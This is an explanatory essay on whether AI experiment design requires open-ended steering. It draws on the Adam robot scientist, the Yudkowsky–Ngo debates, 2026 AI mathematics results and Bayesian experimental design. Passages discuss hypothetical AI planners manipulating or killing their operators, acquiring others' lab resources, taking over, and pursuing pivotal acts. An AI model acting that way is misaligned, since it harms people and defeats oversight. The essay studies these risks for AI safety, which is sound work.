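# Does designing experiments require open-ended steering of the physical world?

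## What does an experiment involve, and what would it mean to steer the world?

In a scientific experiment, someone puts part of the world into a chosen condition and records what happens next. In passive observation, the investigator records what happens without intervening, although philosophers disagree about how sharp the distinction is. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about what a machine would need in order to do science. Some think that a machine able to carry out research would have to be able to steer events in general. Others, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit organisation he founded, think that a system that pursues no goals in the world can do the intellectual work of science. Much of the disagreement is about what an experiment requires, which is easier to judge by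 looking at a particular experiment.

### One experiment, stage by stage

Baker's yeast makes lysine, an amino acid it needs to build proteins, through a chain of chemical reactions. Most steps in such a chain depend on an enzyme, a protein that speeds up one particular reaction, and a gene in the yeast's DNA holds the instructions for making that enzyme. Sometimes biologists know that a reaction takes place but not which gene codes for the enzyme. They can test a candidate gene by growing a strain that lacks it, with and without a nutrient that should make up for the loss. If the gene does code for the enzyme, the nutrient should help this strain more than it helps normal yeast.

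*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, a "robot scientist" at Aberystwyth University in Wales. Adam's software formed hypotheses about yeast genes and designed growth experiments to test them, its robots ran the experiments, and the software analysed the results. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence.

Forming the hypotheses took only computation and changed nothing outside the computer. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how the software listed the enzymes in its model of yeast metabolism that had no known gene, looked up the genes that code for the same enzymes in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. One match suggested that a gene labelled YER152C codes for 2-aminoadipate transaminase,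 an enzyme in the lysine pathway. The software then deduced from the metabolic model which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain without that gene.

Choosing the experiment means picking the strain, the nutrient and the comparisons. In the YER152C test, which Brinkman, Courtot and colleagues (2010) set out in *Modeling biomedical experimental processes with OBI*, the nutrient was L-saccharopine, a compound that yeast normally makes further along the same pathway. Growing the deletion strain both ways is not enough, since the nutrient might help any yeast. Adam therefore grew normal yeast both ways too. In its simplest form the quantity of interest is

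(deletion strain with nutrient − deletion strain without) − (normal strain with nutrient − normal strain without),

where each term is some measure of growth. A result near zero counts against the hypothesis. Choosing well saves a good deal of money: with an earlier version of the system, King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, cut costs to about a third of what they were when the system always took the cheapest experiment, and to a hundredth of the cost of choosing at random. But a choice, too, is only a result in a computer's memory until somebody acts on it.

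The protocol turns the choice into instructions. Adam's software wrote plate layouts, which specify the strain and solution for each small well of a plastic plate, and lists of volumes for the machines that dispense liquids. It arranged the wells in a Latin square, with each treatment once in every row and column, so that a warm edge of the plate would not affect one treatment more than the others. This mattered because the differences could be small. Adam found evidence that three separate genes code for this enzyme, so a strain that has lost one may compensate with the others.

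Only when the robots run the protocol does anything in the laboratory move toward a target value. These are the main variables, with the settings that King and colleagues report:

| Variable | Target value | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| The gene | Absent in one strain, present in the other | The biologists who made the strains, before the experiment |
| Strain in each well | As the plate layout specifies | Robot arms and liquid handlers, drawing on a freezer library |
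| Cells at the start | A defined quantity | Liquid handlers |
| Growth medium | A minimal medium, plus up to four nutrients from a choice of six | Liquid handlers |
| Temperature | 30 °C | Automated incubators |
| Growth | None | Nothing; plate readers record it at least every half hour |

In an experiment to test how a gene affects yeast growth, the experimenter sets the inputs but doesn't steer the growth itself. If they adjusted the growth to match the curve they expected, they would learn nothing about the gene.

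Debugging is less orderly. King and colleagues call Adam's hardware and software "brittle". It could run for a few days unattended, but they advised keeping a technician nearby. According to Sparkes and colleagues, faulty instruments, flawed plastic plates and misplaced plates were easier for a person to notice and fix. So at this stage a person does much of the intervening, and adjusts whatever they suspect is causing the problem.

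Researchers can take a long time to suspect the right cause. Since the 1970s, biologists had believed that yeast without a gene called *MET15* could not grow unless they supplied it with organic sulfur compounds. In *On the illusion of auxotrophy*, Van Oss, Parikh and colleagues (2022) reported that such yeast grew anyway after a machine had transferred it in a grid of small colonies. They tested the medium for contamination and found none. They crossed the strain with normal yeast, and the pattern among the offspring made a second mutation an unlikely explanation. Then they deleted the gene afresh in a different strain, which also grew. The earlier failures to grow were largely due to hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that these cells give off and that builds up in thick patches and liquid cultures. When the researchers added a chemical that binds the gas, the yeast grew there too. Biologists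 had run growth tests for decades without considering how well gas escapes from a culture.

Interpreting the result also takes place on the computer. Adam's software smoothed the growth curves, extracted features such as growth rate, and used a statistical classifier to test whether the deletion strain responded to the nutrient differently from normal yeast. For YER152C the classifier was right at best 74 percent of the time, a score that random labelling would match or beat about 3 percent of the time. This evidence was fairly weak and indirect, so King and colleagues purified the protein and tested its activity in a test tube. That confirmed the conclusion, but it was a new experiment in which people did the physical work. Another of Adam's conclusions was probably wrong. The software attributed one strain's growth pattern to a missing enzyme, but the gene was already known to code for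 part of a regulatory protein that could produce the same pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include that sort of regulation, so the software could not generate that explanation.

### Intervention, prediction and steering

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, whereas an observation records the value that the variable happens to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) adds a condition: the process that sets the variable must override its usual causes while leaving the other causal processes alone. A barometer shows why this matters. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so a low reading makes a storm more probable. Forcing the needle down by hand does not. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which the encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, with X for the reading and Y for the storm,

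P(Y | X = low) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = low)) = P(Y).

The "do" marks a value that someone or something has set. Deleting a yeast gene is such an intervention, provided the rest of the genome stays unchanged. An intervention need not be a human action, since a coin toss can determine who gets the drug in a trial.

*Prediction* means assigning probabilities to what one will observe. *Steering* means choosing actions because one expects them to bring about a particular state of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of halting the development of superhuman AI, draw this distinction in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All predictions can be judged by the same standard, which is what actually happens. For example, a scoring rule can give each forecaster the logarithm of the probability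 they assigned to the actual outcome. Good forecasters with the same information therefore tend to converge. Skill at steering doesn't determine the destination, so two equally skilled generals can steer toward opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the two abilities can be separated in a very capable machine, partly because good predictions sometimes require experiments.

Steering also varies in how much it is allowed to change. Their example of a narrow steerer is the chess program Stockfish, which forces the board toward checkmate using only legal moves. This is *bounded steering*, in which somebody has fixed in advance which variables may change and within what range. Adam is a laboratory example. Its software could choose up to four of six nutrients, which gives 57 possible media including the plain one, and combine these with any of several thousand strains, but people had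 set all of these options. *Open-ended steering* has no preset list of options. A planner told to find the gene by whatever means it thinks useful might order new strains, rewrite the software that controls the robots, or talk the laboratory manager into giving it someone else's incubators. Each of these could be a sensible step toward the answer, which is why the absence of a list worries people.

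Whether a system is *agentic* is a separate question, and agency comes in degrees. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero break it into three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning. A classifier that only learns to match its data does not, though it acquires a preference if its designers count errors on one class double. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger, because an intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with affordances but no goals has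 no reason to use them in any particular direction. However, a system whose advice people follow has an affordance of a sort, so the first half of that argument needs some care. By these criteria, Adam had modest affordances, a narrow goal set by its designers, and intelligence limited mostly to yeast metabolism.

### Three questions that often run together

Philosophers disagree about whether every experiment requires intervention. Radder (2009), in *The philosophy of scientific experimentation*, holds that experimenters must intervene in the material world and control the surroundings of the experiment as well as the object of study. When André-Marie Ampère studied how electric currents act on a magnetic needle in the 1820s, he had to keep the earth's own magnetism from spoiling the result. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Intervention and experiment*, argues that experiments are defined by control,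 and that intervention is only one way to get it. The astronomers who measured starlight during the 1919 eclipse did not move the sun, and the detectors that first registered gravitational waves did nothing to the black holes that produced them. Mikhalevich is right about the black holes, but people still had to build two instruments several kilometres long in remote places. For the question of what a scientific machine must be able to do, that construction counts as steering too, even though none of it touches the object of study.

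Whoever chooses an experiment does not have to carry it out. *Highly-automated, high-throughput replication of yeast-based logic circuit design assessments* describes yeast experiments at Strateos, a company whose customers specify a protocol remotely and whose robots carry it out. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* points out that such "cloud laboratories" follow a human operator's instructions, whereas a robot scientist also forms the hypotheses and designs the experiments. Even within the robot scientist Adam, planning and execution were separate. The planning software ran on a server and sent layouts and volumes to four other computers, which controlled the robots. A chooser that only hands over a protocol can still cause harm, because robots or technicians who follow it faithfully produce whatever effects the chooser selected, including any they did not foresee.

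*Must the range of states and means be left open?* Adam's results show that a fixed set of options is enough for at least some discoveries, though King and colleagues call the knowledge Adam produced modest. The *MET15* case is harder to classify. The biologists could not have found the gas by varying only the usual factors of strain, nutrients and temperature, but they used established laboratory techniques throughout, from analysing the medium to crossing the strains. Whether their work counts as open-ended depends on how long a list of permitted steps can grow and who may add to it.

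The answers matter for AI safety. If science needs only bounded steering, people could get many of the benefits they hope for from scientific AI, such as new medicines, without building a general agent that pursues goals by any means it finds. If science needs open-ended steering, the ability that makes a machine good at experiments would also make it hard to contain, and every restriction on the machine would prevent some discoveries.

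## Why do some researchers say that science requires steering?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, held two long online chats, moderated by Soares, about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Ngo hoped that AI systems could help with difficult research before they became dangerous. The two first discussed theorem proving, a relatively clean case. According to the transcript, Yudkowsky then asked Ngo to guess why he considered scientific problems "significantly thornier".

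Some researchers give three reasons. First, a computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Second, scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist would have to model it, while a theorem prover would not. Third, on many interpretations of science, the AI would have to think up experiments. Yudkowsky called this planning, meaning a search for set-ups "that have particular causal consequences", which differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

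In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting the physical world well sometimes requires a theory of physics, and that developing the theory will often require designing experiments, running them and looking at the results. They imagine someone who is partway through building an apparatus, realises it will need stronger magnets, and has to change course. They give this as one reason to doubt that anybody could build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

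Yudkowsky asked readers of the transcript not to present any one point as his "main" idea, because what he argues depends on where the other person gets stuck. His remarks about experiments are answers to Ngo's questions.

### The argument in steps

Neither text sets out premises. Combined, they suggest something like this:

1. To design an experiment is to search among possible set-ups for one whose results would tell rival hypotheses apart.
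2. To build and run the experiment, somebody has to change the plan when something unexpected happens.
3. For hard scientific problems, nobody can list the useful set-ups or the right changes of plan in advance, so the search has to be general.
4. Training that makes a system very good at such a search also makes it good at finding ways to bring about other outcomes.
5. Therefore a very good experimenter is close to being a general steerer.

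The claim about searching concerns design and is nearly true by definition. The claim about changing the plan concerns execution. The other two premises apply to both design and execution. They are empirical claims, one about what hard problems are like and the other about what training produces. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about these two.

Earlier in the chat Yudkowsky had described the search in abstract terms. A system considers possible inputs, works out the result of each, scores the results and keeps the input with the best score. If x is a set-up, R(x) its predicted results and S the score, the system looks for the x that makes S(R(x)) as large as possible. In experiment design, R(x) contains a prediction for each hypothesis, and S is higher when the predictions are further apart. (The usual choice for S is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that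 the experiment should bring.)

Adam's yeast experiment fits this description. Growing only the strain without the gene, on a plain medium, would score badly because that strain might grow about the same whether or not the hypothesis was true. The full comparison with normal yeast scores better. If S were instead the quantity of yeast at the end, the same search with the same model of metabolism would produce a plan for growing as much yeast as possible.

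So an experimenter and a yeast farmer can use the same planner with different scoring rules. With either rule, Adam's planner can choose only from the options that people gave it. If experiment design is a search, the designer does some steering on paper, though Adam's search covered very little of the world. The farmer's rule gives the highest score to one outcome, plenty of yeast, while the experimenter's rule scores an informative result the same whether or not the yeast grows. That removes one reason to interfere with the yeast, although a planner scored on information may still have reasons to change other things.

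The magnet story resembles real laboratory work. Adam needed a technician nearby, and the biologists who worked on *MET15* had to revise their suspicions several times. However, the story doesn't require the designer and the builder to be the same. A person could report that the magnetic field was too weak, and a design program could rerun its search with that information. The source of the magnets also matters, because ordering a stronger one from a supplier's list is a bounded change of course, while persuading another laboratory to give up theirs is much less bounded.

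Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader claim that would close this gap. They write that even choosing which thoughts to have, and in what order, is an example of steering, because it takes strategy and a choice of tools. They have a point, since a researcher can lose a week to the wrong calculation. But a thinker who picks the next calculation changes only what is in their head or in a computer's memory. If that is enough for steering, then a program that plans a bus route also steers, and "science requires steering" is true in a sense that needn't alarm anyone. An argument for alarm would have to show that skill at organising thoughts carries over to organising events, which is the fourth premise again.

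### A planner that only writes plans

Ngo tried to separate design from execution by asking about a system that makes better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how the system selects its plans. If it selects those that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them, he thought, the work is the same as before, and the people are one more link between the output and the outcome.

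Ngo then suggested that a planner given a description of a situation it isn't in, and planning for that situation, would differ from a system trying to achieve something in its own situation. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner was a coherent idea and said that, if someone managed to build it, it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he worried that someone could give it a description of the real world, and it would then plan for the real world without any change to its internals. Soares said that it would still be producing descriptions of plans, whereas the frightening kind of system would be executing them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference, but said that only one line of code separated the two.

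That reply seems right about capability. Someone can turn an experiment planner into an agent by connecting it to a set of robots, which may take an afternoon. The reply is less persuasive about what the planner would do if nobody connected it, because finding a plan that works if people follow it is different from looking for ways to get people to follow it. Ngo raised this distinction when he asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 percent of its effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating whoever carries out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designed tiny machines and spent even 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal, and that the system itself would have no boundary between the two kinds of thinking, only outputs that lead to results.

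### Do hard problems need a general search?

In a later conversation in the same series, Ngo described to Yudkowsky two pictures of scientific thinking. In the first, discovery takes effort, and the scientist has to be very goal-directed in forming and testing hypotheses. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from a kind of pattern-matching that has little to do with what the insights will lead to in the world. If the second picture is right, an AI could have these insights without being so goal-directed.

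Yudkowsky said the first picture was true and the second false. He argued that flashes of insight come to people who were already looking in places they hadn't picked at random. Even when they search by intuition, past success and failure have trained that intuition, much as people who walk without thinking once learned by falling over.

He also distinguished shallow thinking from deep. He defined shallow thinking as large numbers of memorised patterns that work on problems close to the examples the system learned from. One can test for it by setting a problem slightly outside those examples and seeing whether the system fails. Deep thinking also works on unfamiliar problems. In his view, science has some very shallow steps, many middling ones and a few very deep ones, and it needs all of them to work. The deep steps he named include inventing new ways to represent a question, working out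 which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them, all in areas where examples are too expensive to produce in bulk. He asked why a system that can do that wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans.

Yudkowsky and Ngo used AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a test case for how far narrow systems can go. Yudkowsky thought that designing molecular machines would pose a new kind of intellectual challenge beyond protein folding. Otherwise, he said, people could perhaps do it with a later AlphaFold, as safely as they had used the current one. He argued that AlphaFold lacks the concepts the design work would need and the machinery to invent them. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever ways of combining narrow systems, each filling in for what another couldn't do.

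Ngo also complained that the position was hard to test. Yudkowsky thinks that many published papers contribute nothing to science, so a machine that got its papers past reviewers wouldn't prove much to him. The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky did say he would be surprised by a headline announcing that GPT-4, which hadn't been released yet, was writing reasonable science papers that were correct. He would also be surprised to learn that a system can be a skilful scientist by thinking "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of 1 deep thought per hour". That seemed unlikely to him, though he couldn't rule it out.

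Adam's modest discoveries don't settle this premise, since Yudkowsky was talking about inventing whole technologies. For the hard cases, he mostly offers an account of how discovery seems to work in people. He admitted that he had often failed to get this account across to Ngo and others.

### Red cars and blue cars

To support the premise that the skills are shared, Yudkowsky compared doing science to driving red cars, and getting one's way in the world generally to driving blue ones. He argued that it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because whatever training finds for steering a red car around a corner also works in a blue car. People could try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability, even if it had never driven one and never needed to.

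A comparison like this illustrates the claim without supporting it, since paint obviously makes no difference to driving. Support has to come from cases in which skills that look different turned out to go together, and Yudkowsky gave two. The first is human evolution. Brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be able to build nuclear reactors, though that ability was never selected for. The second is GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in an earlier debate that AI would need separate training in many domains, but GPT-3 picked up a wide range of skills from predicting text alone.

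Ngo argued that reasoning and the pursuit of goals can be separated to some extent, because GPT-3 could do a variety of reasoning tasks and yet wasn't very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if the only way to get a language model to reason had been to train it first to act in complex environments. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was an accumulation of memorised shallow patterns, and that this shallowness explained both its lack of agency and its failure to be a general intelligence.

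Ngo replied more broadly that training shapes which skills a system develops. Human genes can pass on only a little knowledge, so each generation has to relearn nearly everything, and this made people good at unfamiliar tasks. People also evolved while trying to survive in groups where gaining power was an advantage, and science played almost no part in their evolution. Ngo concluded that it should be easier to build a machine that matches Einstein at science than one that matches people at the things they evolved to do, such as taking over. Yudkowsky accepted most of this and agreed, in a broad sense, that science was the easier of the two. But he thought people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far one can improve a machine at science without also making it able to take over.

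Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because someone who doesn't know how various human abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky conceded that too, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be quicker to assume that any mind that could see could also hear. Neither could then draw much support from the other's ignorance, and the question of how much the skills overlap still had to be settled with evidence.

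### How much causal reasoning does an experimenter need?

In a discussion of experiments, Ngo argued that causal impact comes in degrees, and that good science needs some of it but much less than running a company does. Yudkowsky said that the amount mattered less than the underlying facilities. For example, making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would be about as hard as making a hundred million, because nearly all the difficulty lies in being able to make any.

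Ngo agreed about facilities and turned to the ability to reason about how to affect the world. He said that a system can have a little of this ability, and that how much it has may depend on its training data. He imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at extracting patterns from the data but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky was willing to use such limits as one precaution among several, but he doubted that they would hold. He gave the example of a language model called Transformer-XL. Its developers trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000.

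The vaccine comparison works when a first success requires a whole industry, but it works less well for experiments that differ in kind. Adam could predict how yeast responds to a nutrient without being able to predict how a laboratory manager responds to a request, and getting better at predicting yeast would not have taught it to predict managers. The comparison would fit a system that had learned about both through one general method, but people had written Adam's model of yeast by hand.

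Ngo also said that "sensory experience" can mean either the sound and video coming in from a body that the system is piloting or a file with the latest results from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A scientist who learns from something like the file may never need to think of itself as a thing in the world. Yudkowsky replied that this confused the question of whether an AI must model itself to do science with the question of whether its makers have built something that could easily come to model itself by accident. Ngo thought such an accident unlikely. He argued that practically every organism has some model of itself because evolution pushed hard in that direction, and that training on data files would not.

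### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky conceded that looking over data from a collider that the AI neither built nor ran is a real step down from doing science in full. If an AI does science only on observations that it had no hand in producing, he said, the problem loses an important part of its structure, and this is "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He added that training might still produce an active scientist by accident, if that happened to be a simple solution.

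He also described a halfway case, in which the system reasons about causes and effects in only one preprogrammed domain. It would not have learned about the domain in a general way, and the part that did this reasoning would be separable from the rest. Adam comes close to meeting these conditions, because its causal reasoning was programmed in by people and concerned only yeast metabolism. So by Yudkowsky's own description, a machine can design real experiments from this halfway position. He didn't say whether people could keep such a machine there while making it much more capable.

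In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky also conceded that an AI could possibly design molecular machines without ever learning enough about the wider world to notice people, somewhat as a beaver builds dams without being good at much else. He didn't think one would get such an AI by default, but he called it one of the more plausible miracles that one could specify in advance.

Yudkowsky was looking for what he calls a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example, which he says he does not intend to carry out, is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt the world's AI chips. A narrow AI that designs molecular machines might help with such an act, but he could see no pivotal act that consisted only of analysing data. Most people who hope for an AI scientist want something far less demanding, such as a new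 antibiotic. A system that only analyses data can be far too weak for a pivotal act and still be very useful to them in the laboratory.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected mathematics to be shallower than science. Ngo predicted that it would be like Go, where a specialised program beat the best human players. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman, non-agentic prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build than an AI that did science. Mathematics was therefore the field where a narrow system had the best chance of surpassing humans before a more general one did.

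General-purpose models were the first to solve the famous problems. The unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the accepted conjecture about the answer. The model was a general-purpose reasoning system that OpenAI had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor attached to a program for searching through proof strategies. The proof used algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that few people had thought relevant.

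The same week, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues published a narrower approach in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026). They paired language models with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their specialised system settled nine open Erdős problems and 44 other conjectures. They also tried a basic agent that alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean. It solved the same Erdős problems but cost more to run on the hardest ones. Both systems relied on a language model, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a purely mathematical mind that learned by playing against itself.

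By September developers were running very large numbers of general models as agents. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that such a flow can do so when a smooth outside force acts on it. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

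Quanta Magazine described the agents as both autonomous and working under the mathematicians' direction, and both descriptions are fair. People at OpenAI chose the problems and told separate groups to look for a proof or a disproof. When a smaller team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result. Later they used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. So people made the largest changes of direction, though the agents presumably made many smaller ones as they exchanged millions of messages. Ngo's guess about long tasks remains open, because the whole effort took 88 hours, with people stepping in along the way, and a single agent may have stayed on track for much less time.

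The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) recounts that three months earlier, a staff member had asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the hypothesis. The model failed but improved a known result on a related question. Anthropic reports that it then offered to write the work up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Researchers do these things after finishing a proof, and a pure theorem prover would not need to do either.

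The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced the successful proof, working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

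This is some evidence for the premise that the skills come together. The models that solved the famous problems could also write code and use what they read, and in the Navier–Stokes case they worked in large groups. It is weaker evidence that the skills have to come together. AI companies train general models because they can sell them for many purposes, and once such a model can do mathematics, they have little reason to build a narrow one. Nobody has shown that a narrow model couldn't have solved these problems. The unit distance proof also gives Ngo's side some support, since that model made a major discovery by thinking and writing, without a large group of other agents.

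The results are weaker evidence about experiments. Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". But Williams raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't reach far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. OpenAI expects the abilities behind the unit distance proof to be useful in biology and physics, but a geometry proof doesn't test whether they are.

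Much depends on what counts as testable. Lean can check a step of a proof without anyone building anything, and a developer can run it as often as the computers allow. A yeast culture takes a day or more to grow, and the plate may turn out to be faulty. In the later 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky himself stressed that real tests are expensive and that simulating them would be even more expensive. He added that if you have too few real examples to train an AI, you also have too few to train another AI to generate more.

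## How is the most informative experiment calculated?

When each test takes a day and may fail, it helps to work out in advance which one is likely to be the most informative. The standard mathematical method for this is *Bayesian experimental design*. Its central idea appears in Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which took a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

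### Beliefs, predictions and a score

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review how statisticians use the idea today. They call the controllable aspects of an experiment its design, which for the robot scientist Adam included the yeast strain and the nutrients. To score a design, one needs a *prior*, which gives each rival theory a probability before the experiment. One also needs a prediction from each theory, in the form of a probability for every possible outcome. After the experiment, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

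p(theory | outcome, e) = p(theory) × p(outcome | theory, e) / p(outcome | e)

Here e is the experiment, and p(outcome | e) is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by the prior. A theory gains probability if it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than this average.

The other thing to measure is uncertainty. Shannon's measure, entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the theories. Its unit is the bit. Two equally likely theories give an entropy of one bit, and certainty gives zero.

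Nobody knows the outcome beforehand, so one works out how much uncertainty each possible outcome would leave and takes the average, giving likelier outcomes more weight. The *expected information gain* is the difference between the present uncertainty and that average:

EIG(e) = H[p(theory)] − E over outcomes of H[p(theory | outcome, e)]

One calculates this for every candidate experiment and picks the highest.

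### Two tests compared

Suppose a biologist thinks a gene is equally likely to code for a certain enzyme (theory 1) or not (theory 2). The uncertainty is then one bit. Test A comes out positive with probability 0.9 if theory 1 is true and 0.1 if theory 2 is true. For Test B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

For Test A, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After a positive result, the probability of theory 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and theory 2 has the remaining 0.1. The uncertainty left is

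−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

A negative result reverses the two probabilities and leaves the same 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The same calculation gives a much lower figure for Test B.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of theory 1 after a positive result | 0.9 | 0.6 |
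| Probability of theory 1 after a negative result | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average uncertainty left, in bits | 0.469 | 0.971 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.531 | 0.029 |

A positive result from Test A multiplies the odds on theory 1 by 9, while one from Test B multiplies them by 1.5. The biologist would need five or six more positives than negatives from Test B to learn as much as from one positive on Test A.

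A particular result can also increase uncertainty, even though the expected gain is never negative. If Test A has come out positive once, running it again has an expected gain of only about 0.21 bits, and there is an 18 percent chance that the second result will be negative. A negative result would return the two theories to even odds and raise the uncertainty back to one bit.

One might think that the best experiment is simply the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. An equivalent form of the formula shows why that is wrong:

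EIG(e) = H[p(outcome | e)] − average over theories of H[p(outcome | theory, e)]

The second term is the unpredictability that would remain even if the experimenter knew which theory was true. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Twenty Questions, in which the player has to identify a celebrity. Suppose the player knows the celebrity is a man born in the twentieth century. "Is he European?" splits the candidates fairly evenly, and each candidate has a clear answer. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the gain is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict, but it would stay hard to predict even if the player knew who he was, so the gain is 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits.

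With two theories and two outcomes, the calculation can be done by hand. It takes a lot of computation when the theories contain unknown quantities that can take any value, because each simulated outcome then needs its own average over the theories. A thousand outcomes, with a thousand versions of the theory for each, require a million evaluations for one candidate experiment. Rainforth and colleagues describe faster approximations, which they say have made the method practical for problems where it previously wasn't.

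### What the score rewards

The formula treats positive and negative results the same way, so swapping the two labels doesn't change its value. The experimenter also can't use it to push their own beliefs in a chosen direction. As long as they predict and update with the same probabilities, the average of their possible later beliefs equals the belief they started with. For Test A, the biologist's average later belief in theory 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as before the test.

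This indifference depends on scoring the experiment before it happens. Suppose a test comes out positive with probability 0.9 under theory 1 and 0.5 under theory 2. If the theories start out equally likely, a positive result reduces the uncertainty by about 0.06 bits and a negative one by about 0.35. A system rewarded after the result for the actual reduction would therefore get more reward if the test came out negative. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, trained language models with rewards based on either the expected or the actual reduction. They found that the expected reduction generally gave better results because it is less noisy. It also makes the reward for a given experiment the same whatever the result.

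The calculation nevertheless selects something to do. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) formally defines an experiment as an intervention on the system, a starting state and a rule for choosing the inputs over time. The selected experiment therefore describes a physical set-up, and whoever runs it steers that part of the world to match the description.

So choosing a single experiment well doesn't require wanting a particular result. It also doesn't require an open-ended choice of means, because the formula works on any list of candidates, even a very short one. This supports those who want to separate experiment design from open-ended steering, such as LawZero, whose Scientist AI would propose experiments with this kind of calculation. But the chosen experiment may still be harmful. In one of Murphy's tests, the experiments are meals and insulin doses for simulated patients with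 diabetes. The information gain contains no term for the patient's health, so on a real patient a dangerous dose could score very well. Somebody has to leave such doses off the list or add a penalty for them. Planning several experiments ahead is a separate difficulty, because a step can then be worth taking for what it makes possible later.

### The list of candidates

The highest-scoring experiment on a list may still be uninformative if the list omits better ones. If Test A is missing, Test B scores highest, and the biologist who runs it learns almost nothing. In the celebrity example, the second-best question, after "Is he European?", is whether he is an artist, which gains 0.15 bits. Leaving "Is he European?" off the list would lose more than four-fifths of the available information, however carefully one calculated the scores.

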